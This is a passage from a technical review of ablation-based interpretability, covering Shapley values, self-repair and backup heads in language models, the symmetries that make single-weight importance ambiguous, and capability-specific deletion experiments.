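$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left[\Delta_1 + (\Delta_{12} - \Delta_2)\right]$$

When two weights back each other up, averaging a weight's effect over the two erasure orders gives $\tfrac12[0 + (1-0)] = \tfrac12$, because all the damage occurs when the second weight is erased. When both weights are required, the average is $\tfrac12[1 + (1-1)] = \tfrac12$, because all the damage occurs when the first is erased. Each weight gets one half in both cases, although erasing it alone scores 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

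The values always add up to the joint effect of deleting all the weights. The cancelling weights get 0.28 and −0.08, which add up to 0.20. The second value is negative because deleting that weight after the first lowers the loss from 1.00 to 0.20, which outweighs the 0.64 increase when it is deleted first.

The average therefore hides the circumstances in which a weight matters. An engineer can safely delete one weight of a backup pair but neither weight of a required pair, and the Shapley value doesn't distinguish the two pairs. It also depends heavily on how weights behave in badly damaged networks. When weights are erased in random order, on average half of the others are already gone before a given weight is erased. A language model in that state would probably write nonsense, and a weight's effect there is weak evidence of its role in the intact model.

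An exact calculation needs the loss for all $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ weights. That is about 524,000 subsets for 19 weights and about 2 quadrillion for 51, so in practice researchers sample the orders.

### Multiple deletions in small networks

Neuroscientists call deletions lesions, after the brain injuries they use to infer what each region does. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) tested this kind of inference on networks that control artificial agents. They gave each neuron the contribution value that best predicted how the agent would perform after several lesions at once. These values predicted the results of multiple lesions significantly better than values from single lesions did.

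Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) showed why single lesions can mislead in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. Twelve neurons receive a compressed version of two game frames, and six stand for the possible actions. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random actions and 1,652 for a human player.

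The researchers deleted each neuron and each connection on its own, and had each damaged network play 512 trials of 16 games. They couldn't test every combination of deletions, so they sampled 1,000 deletion orders for the neurons and 1,000 for the connections. This gave them about 70,000 different sets of deletions from which to estimate Shapley values.

Of the single-neuron deletions, removing input −1 or input −9 did the most harm. Deleting neuron 0 had almost no effect, but the most harmful connection to delete was the one from neuron 0 to itself.

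| Deleted | Effect on play |
|---|---|
| Loop from neuron 0 to itself | the most harmful single deletion |
| Connection from input −4 to neuron 0 | almost none |
| Both of these connections | play restored |
| Neuron 0, with all 11 of its connections | almost none |

Neuron 0 is the output for taking no action. Input −4 excites it, and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, neuron 0 overpowers the other outputs, so the agent stays put and gets shot. The loop is critical only because input −4 excites neuron 0, and the network would be better off without that connection. Brain researchers have known of similar cases since the 1960s, when Sprague found that, in cats, a second lesion could restore vision-guided behaviour that a first one had disrupted.

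The Shapley values reflect this relationship. The loop has a high value, the connection from input −4 has a large negative one, and neuron 0 ranks first among the neurons. Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions gave a biased ranking. This is convincing for the connection from input −4, whose harmful effect never appears when it alone is deleted. But the single-lesion result for neuron 0 is correct, because the intact network plays just as well without it. Its high Shapley value comes from networks in which other parts are missing too.

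Their study also shows that a second measure can wrongly seem to confirm a ranking based on single deletions. For each single deletion, Fakhar and Hilgetag recorded how much the correlations between the neurons' activities changed. The deletions that changed these correlations most also tended to lower the score most. But both measures came from the same single deletions, and the changes in correlation were unrelated to the Shapley values.

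### Self-repair in language models

In a language model, later layers can make up for a deleted component, which researchers call self-repair. To measure it, they compare the component's direct effect on a token's logit with how far the logit falls when the component is deleted. A logit is the model's raw score for a token, before conversion to probabilities. The direct effect is the amount that the component's own output adds to the logit, which researchers can calculate because every component adds its output to the residual stream. Without self-repair, deletion should lower the logit by at least this much, because later layers that use the output should also work less well.

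McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a version of the language model Chinchilla with 7 billion weights in *The Hydra Effect*. On prompts that asked for facts, deleting a layer usually lowered the logit of the most likely token by less than the layer's direct effect on it. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, and some later feed-forward blocks that normally lower this logit lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so self-repair can arise without such training.

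Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurement to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but deleting the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the logit rose after the deletion.

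Possibly 30% of this repair involves no other head or neuron. Deleting a head often shortens the model's final vector, and the normalisation before the prediction then scales up everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda tested this for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where that head mattered most. The vector became shorter on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. Some of the apparent repair therefore results from the way researchers delete components.

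### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small, on the task that Li and Janson used, where the model completes a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. The usual measure is the margin, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) deleted the three heads that do most to copy the correct name to the output. The margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight heads that earlier researchers had identified as backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held these eight heads at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Deleting all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

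Gong and colleagues also proved that a backup and a useless component can have the same activation, the same gradient and a single-deletion effect of zero while the main part is working. A saliency score that uses only these quantities cannot distinguish the two, however accurately it estimates the effect of a single deletion.

Their solution is to delete the main part first and then measure how much the effect of deleting each remaining component grows. This growth captures all the interactions between the component and the deleted part without listing them, so the method needs only two deletions per component. In GPT-2 small, a known backup had a 94% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen other head. With the best score computed on the intact model, that figure was 67%, and random scoring would give 50%.

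To use the method, a researcher must already know the main part. The method was also much less accurate outside this well-studied case. Its scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven of twelve further tests on other groups of heads, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, question whether some of the backup heads really act as backups. They replaced each head's activation with its activation on a similar sentence in which no name is repeated. Four of the eight backup heads behaved much like the main heads, but three of these four had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were disabled. Another of the eight did act as a backup, and its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads were disabled. The choice of replacement value may explain part of the disagreement, because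 Gong and colleagues set the heads' activations to zero instead.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found cancellation on a large scale. Deleting the 26 heads of the documented circuit, the set thought to perform this task, lowered the margin by 4.75, but deleting all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the margin when the circuit is intact but reduce it by 1.08 when the circuit is deleted.

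### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent repair comes from a component that was already opposing the deleted one, rather than from a backup that switches on when another part fails. Deleting a component also weakens this cancellation, so the output changes less than the component's direct effect would suggest.

A single deletion compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a backup that switches on from a counterweight. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal gradually in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, which classified statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal value ($\lambda = 1$), through a neutral one ($\lambda = 0$), to their value for the opposite statement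 ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the correct verdict.

A backup that switches on should contribute nothing extra until the signal falls below some level. Instead, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, which makes them counterweights. The other 16 had a positive slope and passed the signal on. Lines fitted to three steps predicted two steps in between fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

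This is good evidence that many compensating components respond in proportion to the signal. It is weaker evidence about how common counterweights are, because Ahmad and colleagues examined only components whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. They studied one task in these four models, plus the name task in GPT-2 small. On the name task, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights.

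Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both kinds of compensation in six Pythia models, which differ in size but share the same training data. They deleted heads that retrieve the correct name and divided the compensation into three parts:

$$\text{margin lost} = \text{direct effect removed} - \text{suppression released} - \text{backup response} - \text{normalisation}$$

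The suppression comes from heads that lower the logit of a name the model already favours. When the model favours the name less, these heads lower its logit less. The backup response is the net change in the contributions of all the other components.

Gupta and colleagues tested how much the compensation matters by holding the responding heads at their normal outputs. The table shows the margin lost in three of the models. A negative number means the margin rose.

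| Model | Direct effect removed | Margin lost | Margin lost, backups held | Margin lost, backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model made up for the whole loss, mostly because its suppressing heads lowered the margin less after the deletion. The largest made up for only about a third of it. Its suppressing heads normally lower the margin by 0.2, compared with 1.1 in the smallest model, so weakening them can recover less. With both kinds of compensation blocked, the deletion lowered the margin by more than the direct effect in the two larger models, as one would expect if later layers also use the deleted heads' output.

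A deletion that looks harmless in a small model may therefore do real damage in a large one. Gupta and colleagues saw the same overall trend when they rounded the heads' weights to 4 bits instead of deleting the heads. However, all of these results come from the name task.

Cancellation also occurs in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream, using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2. If the two additions are equally long, each layer undoes about a fifth of what the previous one added. The pattern appeared on nearly all tokens in trained models but was absent before training. When the researchers changed the strength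 of one layer's addition, the next layer's correction changed to match.

This is firmer evidence of cancellation than Mishra's sums over neurons in reasoning models, where the effects of single neurons were too small to distinguish from noise. But the pattern can't explain all self-repair, because GPT-2 is one of the two families without it.

### What a small effect leaves open

A network may use a weight even if erasing it has little effect. The weight may have a backup, or deleting it may free another weight to offset most of the loss. It may also help on some inputs and do equal harm on others. For compression, the reason doesn't matter if only that weight is removed. But both weights in a backup pair score zero, so an engineer who deletes weights by their individual scores will remove both. Measuring the effects again after each deletion prevents this, because the second weight's score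 rises sharply once the first is gone, but it requires a new ranking for every weight removed.

Erasing a set of weights together can have little effect even when some of them are important individually. Deleting neuron 0 with all its connections left the Space Invaders network playing normally, although one of those connections was the most critical in the network.

Testing every combination for interactions is feasible only for large components, such as attention heads. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. A model with 7 billion weights has about $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ pairs of weights, which would take nearly 800 billion years to test at one second each. There is no known shortcut for predicting the outcome. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared the joint effect of deleting an attention head and a feed-forward block with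 the sum of their single effects in only three cases, and found no rule for whether the joint effect would be larger or smaller.

Researchers can still test particular explanations for a small effect. If they suspect that the weight is a backup, they can delete the part it might be backing up and measure the weight's effect again. If they suspect that later layers are compensating, they can hold those layers at their normal outputs while they delete the weight. A weight that still has no effect is more likely to be unused, but this conclusion applies only to the inputs tested and the parts that the researchers deleted or held.

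## Units: whether a single weight is the right thing to erase

Ranking weights makes sense only if a single weight is a natural part of the computation. But it may be an artefact of the coordinates used to describe the network, just as a place's map coordinates depend on how the grid is drawn.

### Rotating the residual stream

Suppose a residual stream has only two coordinates. Neuron A writes 10 to the first coordinate and nothing to the second. Neuron B writes 6 to the first and −6 to the second. If we rotate every vector in the stream by 45 degrees and change the next matrix so that it rotates them back, the output stays the same for every input, but the weights change. A's single weight of 10 becomes two weights of about 7.07, and B's two weights become a single weight of about 8.49.

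Suppose both neurons have an activation of 1, and the loss is the squared distance between the network's output and the intact network's output. Deleting a weight of size $w$ then raises the loss by $w^2$.

| Weight | Original value | Erasure effect | Rotated value | Erasure effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to coordinate 1 | 10 | 100 | 7.07 | 50 |
| A to coordinate 2 | 0 | 0 | 7.07 | 50 |
| B to coordinate 1 | 6 | 36 | 8.49 | 72 |
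| B to coordinate 2 | −6 | 36 | 0 | 0 |

The original and rotated networks compute the same function, but the most important weight belongs to A in the original and to B in the rotated one. Erasing a whole neuron has the same effect in both networks, 100 for A and 72 for B.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that a full transformer has the same symmetry. If $Q$ is a rotation matrix, the model's output stays the same under the replacements

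$$x \to Qx, \qquad W_{\text{read}} \to W_{\text{read}}\,Q^{\mathsf T}, \qquad W_{\text{write}} \to Q\,W_{\text{write}}$$

where $W_{\text{read}}$ stands for every matrix that takes its input from the stream and $W_{\text{write}}$ for every matrix that adds to it. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so it makes no difference whether the model normalises before or after rotating. Engineers must first fold the learned weights that follow normalisation into the next matrix. Some older models also subtract the average of the coordinates when they normalise. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this singles out one direction, so the subtraction has to move into the neighbouring matrices too.

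In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested random rotations on a model with 200 million weights. The rotations changed its loss, which was about 3.02, by far less than retraining it from a different starting point would.

Compression methods use the symmetry in two opposite ways. SliceGPT rotates the stream so that most of its variation falls on a few coordinates, then deletes the others. This removed up to 25% of the weights of LLaMA-2-70B while preserving 99% of its performance on a set of benchmarks. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) instead spreads the outlier coordinates evenly over the stream, which makes the values easier to round to 4 bits. Such a rotation would turn a super weight in a stream of 4,096 coordinates into 4,096 weights, each about 1/64 of its size.

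In *DenoiseRotator*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched for rotations that concentrate importance in as few weights as possible. They then deleted half of the weights, using three standard scores to choose which ones. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2.

| Score | Qwen2.5-72B, original | Qwen2.5-72B, rotated | LLaMA-3-70B, original | LLaMA-3-70B, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None deleted | 3.88 | 3.88 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
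| Magnitude | 734.04 | 5.37 | 10.58 | 7.00 |
| Wanda | 5.22 | 4.94 | 5.80 | 4.73 |
| SparseGPT | 4.94 | 4.78 | 5.99 | 4.61 |

Deleting the smallest half of the weights destroys Qwen2.5-72B in its original coordinates but does only moderate damage in the rotated ones. The rotated models have a slight advantage in this comparison because they need an extra matrix in each layer (about 6.7% more weights in LLaMA-3-8B), but these matrices only convert between coordinate systems, so they can hardly account for the difference. Gu and colleagues also proved that a rotation preserves the total importance of a layer's weights, as measured by the Optimal Brain Damage score. In the small example, the four erasure effects add up to 172 before and after the rotation.

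A good rotation must account for both the weights and the activations. *RoShift* (2026) points out that removing a coordinate that varies little can still cause a large error if the weights on it are large.

### Rescaling a neuron

Neurons have a different symmetry. A ReLU neuron turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged, so for any positive number $c$

$$\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$$

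Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. An incoming weight of 2 becomes 20, and an outgoing weight of 3 becomes 0.3, so rescaling can reverse a ranking by magnitude. But setting either weight to zero has the same effect on the output before and after the rescaling.

The product of weight and gradient is also unaffected, since the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the weight grows. The Optimal Brain Damage score is unaffected too. Wanda's score changes for the incoming weights, but by the same factor for all of them, so their order within each neuron doesn't change.

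Erasing a weight has the same effect after rescaling, which keeps each weight separate and leaves zeros at zero, but not after rotation, which mixes the weights. For example, deleting B's weight of 6 in the original network is equivalent to changing 8.49 to 4.24 and 0 to −4.24 in the rotated one, which sets neither weight to zero.

### Which coordinates are arbitrary

The residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's output, provided the surrounding weights are adjusted to match, because only matrices and normalisation act on it directly. Inside a feed-forward block, however, each neuron applies its function to its own sum, so rotating the neurons can change the result. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. No change to the surrounding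 weights corrects this for every input, so neurons can in general be reordered or rescaled but not mixed.

QuaRot builds the residual stream's rotation into the stored weights, but because of this limit it has to rotate the neurons' activations while the model is running.

| Part of the model | Can changes to the weights alone absorb a rotation? |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | Yes |
| Values that one attention head copies | Yes |
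| Queries and keys, which set a head's attention | Not in general, if the model encodes position by rotating them |
| Feed-forward neurons | No |

Each column of a down-projection matrix corresponds to one neuron, while the rows correspond to residual-stream coordinates that could have been chosen differently. A whole neuron is therefore a better-defined unit than any one of its weights, but it may still be too small to measure reliably. In Mishra's experiment, rankings became repeatable only for groups of about 100 neurons.

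### Coordinates that training makes special

The main objection to the symmetry argument is that training doesn't choose coordinates at random. If it did, a strong signal would usually be spread over the whole stream, and super weights would be very unlikely. Researchers test for special coordinates with kurtosis, which measures how heavily a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,(x_i-\bar{x})^4}{\big(\mathbb{E}\,(x_i-\bar{x})^2\big)^2}$$

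Here $x_i$ runs over the coordinates of one token's vector. In randomly chosen coordinates, the kurtosis should be about 3. Elhage and colleagues found much higher values in their model, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer had outliers. Rotating the activations brought the kurtosis down to almost exactly 3.

They first suspected normalisation, but the outliers remained when they removed its dependence on the coordinates. They also trained models with a different random rotation at every point where a layer reads from or writes to the stream. These models performed as well as the ordinary one and had almost no outliers, so transformers don't need special coordinates to work well. The remaining possible cause was Adam, the usual training algorithm. It adjusts the step size separately for each weight, according to that weight's past gradients, so its steps depend on the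 coordinates.

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this on a model with 12 million weights. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent, whose steps follow the gradient. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and about 3 with gradient descent in a version of GPT-2. Their gradient-descent model had the worst perplexity, so its low kurtosis could have been a sign of poor training. Caples and Neuhaus avoided this problem by training their gradient-descent model for about 16 times as many steps as their Adam model, until both had the same loss.

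Kaul and colleagues also found that the largest weights act on the outlier coordinates. When they ran Adam in rotated coordinates and changed the attention formula, kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1 and the model performed no worse. They suspect that the outlier coordinates are a by-product of the optimiser and don't represent anything meaningful in the text.

Adam seems to benefit from the ordinary coordinates of the weights. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam performs worse when a rotation mixes all of a model's weights, and less so when it mixes weights only within a layer. This is compatible with the findings of Elhage and colleagues, who rotated only the residual stream.

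Adam isn't the only cause. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.4 billion weights using Muon, an optimiser that adjusts the directions of a whole matrix instead of its individual entries.

| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the token vectors | 1,575.12 |
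| Muon throughout | 361.35 |
| Muon with Adam for the token vectors, a single scale in normalisation and an extra matrix next to the token vectors | 0.04 |

Changing the optimiser alone was not enough, because the normalisation weights still scaled each coordinate separately. Newer models may therefore have special coordinates for different reasons from older ones. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that Kimi K2 was trained with a variant of Muon, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as other adopters.

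Outlier coordinates can also be useful because they shrink the rest of the vector at normalisation, as massive activations do. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes an experiment in which trainable weights placed before normalisation did this instead. The largest activation fell from 1,960 to 988, and no single coordinate was persistently high. In a model with this design, the stream can no longer be rotated freely, because those weights act on individual coordinates and can't be folded into a later matrix.

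The objection therefore succeeds for a few coordinates. Erasing a super weight measures something real about a trained model, but its effect sits in *one* weight largely because of how the model was trained. Most of the stream may still be close to arbitrary. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared independently trained small transformers and found that their streams differed by essentially a random rotation. After fitting one rotation for each pair, McCann could transfer directions with a known meaning from one model to the other.

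### Splitting matrices into components

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for units that need not line up with weights, neurons or heads. They approximate each weight matrix by a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\mathsf T}$$

Subcomponent $c$ measures how strongly the input points in the direction $v_c$ and writes a proportional amount in the direction $u_c$. In the small example, a single subcomponent produces everything that neuron A writes, whether that takes one weight or two. A rotation turns the direction $u_c$ but doesn't split the subcomponent.

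For each token, a separate network assigns every subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training keeps these importances as low as possible while preserving the model's predictions under partial deletions. Each deletion multiplies the subcomponents by masks $m_c$:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^{\mathsf T}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has to stay. One with an importance of 0 can be kept, weakened or removed, and the model should work with any combination of these choices. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method uses random masks, which take any permitted value with equal probability, and adversarial masks, which come from a search for the permitted values that change the predictions most.

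Testing every combination of the unneeded subcomponents is stricter than removing them all together, which would make two that cancel each other seem unneeded. Testing every combination also prevents the method from creating a separate subcomponent for each kind of input, because turning the unused ones back on would spoil the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They found 9,972 subcomponents in use, and an average of 205 mattered for any one token.

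| Subcomponents kept | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All | 2.72 |
| Random masks | 2.84 |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

These increases are larger than they look, because the original model had already reached a loss of 2.84 after 27% of its training and 3.02 after 8%. The 205 subcomponents reproduce much of the model's behaviour but lack a good deal of what it learned later.

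The adversarial results are worse. Bushnaq and colleagues used the KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, to measure how far the predictions moved. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.8 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. So removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents changes the predictions drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. A long search can also accumulate thousands of individually negligible effects. Even so, the decomposition meets its own requirement only for random masks and short searches.

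There is better evidence that the subcomponents are not an artefact of the method's settings. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted differently from the figure above). With transcoders, a rival method that replaces feed-forward blocks with simpler substitutes, the number of parts in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

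The results also cast doubt on attention heads as units. Attention to the previous token depends on a pair of subcomponents that span several heads, and removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens across those heads. One of the heads, in the second layer, attends mainly to the previous token, and researchers would normally call it the previous-token head. Erasing it alone would miss the part of the behaviour that the other heads carry out.

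Some subcomponents still seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input pointed along $v_c$ or in the opposite direction, so they may not be the smallest meaningful parts either.

### Training with most weights at zero

Another approach is to train a model whose individual weights are meaningful from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

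Limiting the number of non-zero weights largely removes the freedom to rotate, because it favours coordinates that match the computation. For example, writing 10 to one coordinate takes one non-zero weight, but after a 45-degree rotation it takes two. This is also why Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could interpret single weights in models with such a limit.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation. At the same loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar overall quality.

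This procedure tests *sufficiency*, and the model still performs the task when only the circuit responds to the input. Deleting the circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact tests *necessity*, and this severely impaired performance. The necessity test is more independent of the search, which selects circuits for sufficiency.

The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The neurons and head channels involved have 41 connections in total, so most of those connections are used for something else or not used at all.

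Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a mistake, which is stronger evidence than deletion alone. The circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close the list wrongly, and it did. Long lists also caused this mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. At a given size, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights is an unsolved problem. Gao and colleagues have also trained sparse models to imitate existing ordinary ones, but the results are preliminary.

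### Locating a capability by the size of an edit

*SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) replaces deletion with a trained edit. It adds a rank-two LoRA update, the sum of two terms like $u_c v_c^{\mathsf T}$, to each attention and feed-forward matrix. Training makes the model unable to tell right answers from wrong ones on a chosen task, while penalties keep the edit small and limit its effect on ordinary text.

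In Llama-3.2-1B, SCALPEL's edits lowered accuracy by 20 to 43 percentage points on five tasks. Perplexity was 11.1 before the edits and between 11.1 and 11.2 after them. Eight other methods, which add noise to the parts they rank highest, usually removed less of the capability and did more damage elsewhere. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, one of them raised perplexity to 210. But the comparison is weak evidence about which method finds the right parts, because only SCALPEL trains its edits to avoid side effects.

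To locate a capability, Fu and colleagues measure the size of the edit to each matrix,

$$\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (\Delta W_{ij})^2}$$

and add up the sizes within each layer. They take a larger edit as a sign that the layer encodes the capability more strongly. By this measure, tasks about word forms peak in early layers and tasks about sentence structure in later ones.

This measure has the opposite weakness to the erasure effect. Rescaling a neuron changes the size of an edit, but rotating the stream doesn't. If a neuron's incoming weights are 10 times larger and its outgoing weights 10 times smaller, making the same change to the model takes an edit 10 times larger to the incoming weights or 10 times smaller to the outgoing weights. Llama's neurons aren't ReLU neurons, but they allow a similar rescaling between one of their two sets of incoming weights and their outgoing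 weights. So an edit can be large just because the weights in that matrix are large.

The penalties also steer the edit towards places where a small change disrupts the task without affecting ordinary text. A layer that is essential to both the task and ordinary text would therefore receive little of the edit.

The edit is also not unique, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell by 21 points with a rank-two update but by only 3 points with updates of rank one, four or eight. They see the weaker results at higher ranks as support for the idea that capabilities occupy few dimensions. But a rank-four update can reproduce any rank-two update, so the difference must come from training or chance. The test sets contain only 20 to 40 questions, so chance is a serious possibility.

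A more direct test would apply the finished edit to one layer at a time and measure how much of the capability each layer's edit removes. Repeating the training from several random starting points would show whether the same layers have the largest effect each time. Even if they did, this would show only where the capability is easy to disrupt, which may not be where the model computes it.

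## Specificity: whether a deletion removes one capability or harms the model generally

A deletion is specific to a capability if it harms that capability and leaves the others intact. Deleting a super weight harms the model about as generally as a deletion can, and most other deletions fall between these two extremes.

### Controls, comparison tasks and double dissociations

For comparison, researchers delete a matched control, which is an equal number of other weights with similar magnitudes and locations. If deleting the control does little harm, then the number, magnitude and location of the weights don't fully explain the damage from deleting the chosen set. Li and Subramani's measure of necessity already accounts for the control's loss, so computing it for several tasks gives a rough measure of specificity.

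However, some tasks are easier to disrupt than others. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) discusses this problem in neuropsychology, where researchers infer the structure of the mind from the effects of brain injuries. A patient may be able to read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so this difference isn't evidence that the brain has a separate system for them. Neuropsychologists call such a pattern a resource artefact.

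In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stricter test, the double dissociation. Damage to area A must harm task 1 and spare task 2, and damage to area B must do the reverse. If task 1 were merely more fragile, any damage that harmed task 2 should harm task 1 too.

This test can still mislead if done carelessly. Suppose one system performs both tasks, and as damage increases, performance on task 2 falls steadily while performance on task 1 holds up at first and then collapses.

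| State of the system | Task 1 score | Task 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100 | 100 |
| Mild damage | 95 | 70 |
| Severe damage | 10 | 40 |

The mildly damaged system does better on task 1 than on task 2, and the severely damaged system does better on task 2 than on task 1, so they appear to have opposite deficits. Davies credits the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice with the remedy, which is to compare the two kinds of damage within each task. To show opposite deficits, damage A must hurt task 1 more than damage B does, and damage B must hurt task 2 more. The pattern in the table fails this test because severe damage is worse for both tasks.

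It must also be possible to impair each task without impairing the other. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes an index of double dissociation based on the accuracy lost on the target task and the collateral loss on the other. In one of its task pairs, a small network compares two stimuli, either directly or after a delay that also requires memory. Removing the comparison should harm both tasks, so this pair cannot show a double dissociation even if comparison and memory are completely separate.

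Experiments on networks have found both selective and general damage. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) tested a theory that people repeat familiar words by one route and unfamiliar strings of sounds by another. Deleting each hidden unit of a trained network in turn produced only a single dissociation, because the damage was always slightly greater for the same type of word. Deleting one unit caused error rates of up to 80% on both real and invented words.

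*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer separation across six language models and 46 tasks. Deleting the neurons selected for one language task lowered performance by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. The damaged models made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason. Deleting neurons selected for physical reasoning instead produced well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions. The evidence for this contrast comes from reading sample outputs, so it is less precise than the percentages.

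### Capability regions and *Math Neurosurgery*

To find weights that serve one capability, researchers usually rank the weights twice, once on text that requires the capability and once on general text. They take the top-scoring weights from the first ranking and leave out any that are also at the top of the second:

$$R = \text{top}_k(\text{target}) \setminus \text{top}_k(\text{general})$$

The set $R$ is a capability region. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used this method to look for mathematical reasoning in five models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They summed each weight's Wanda score over 500 samples. In each layer, they took the top-scoring weights for GSM8K and excluded any that were also top-scoring for a second dataset, which was either RACE, a reading comprehension test, or MMLU.

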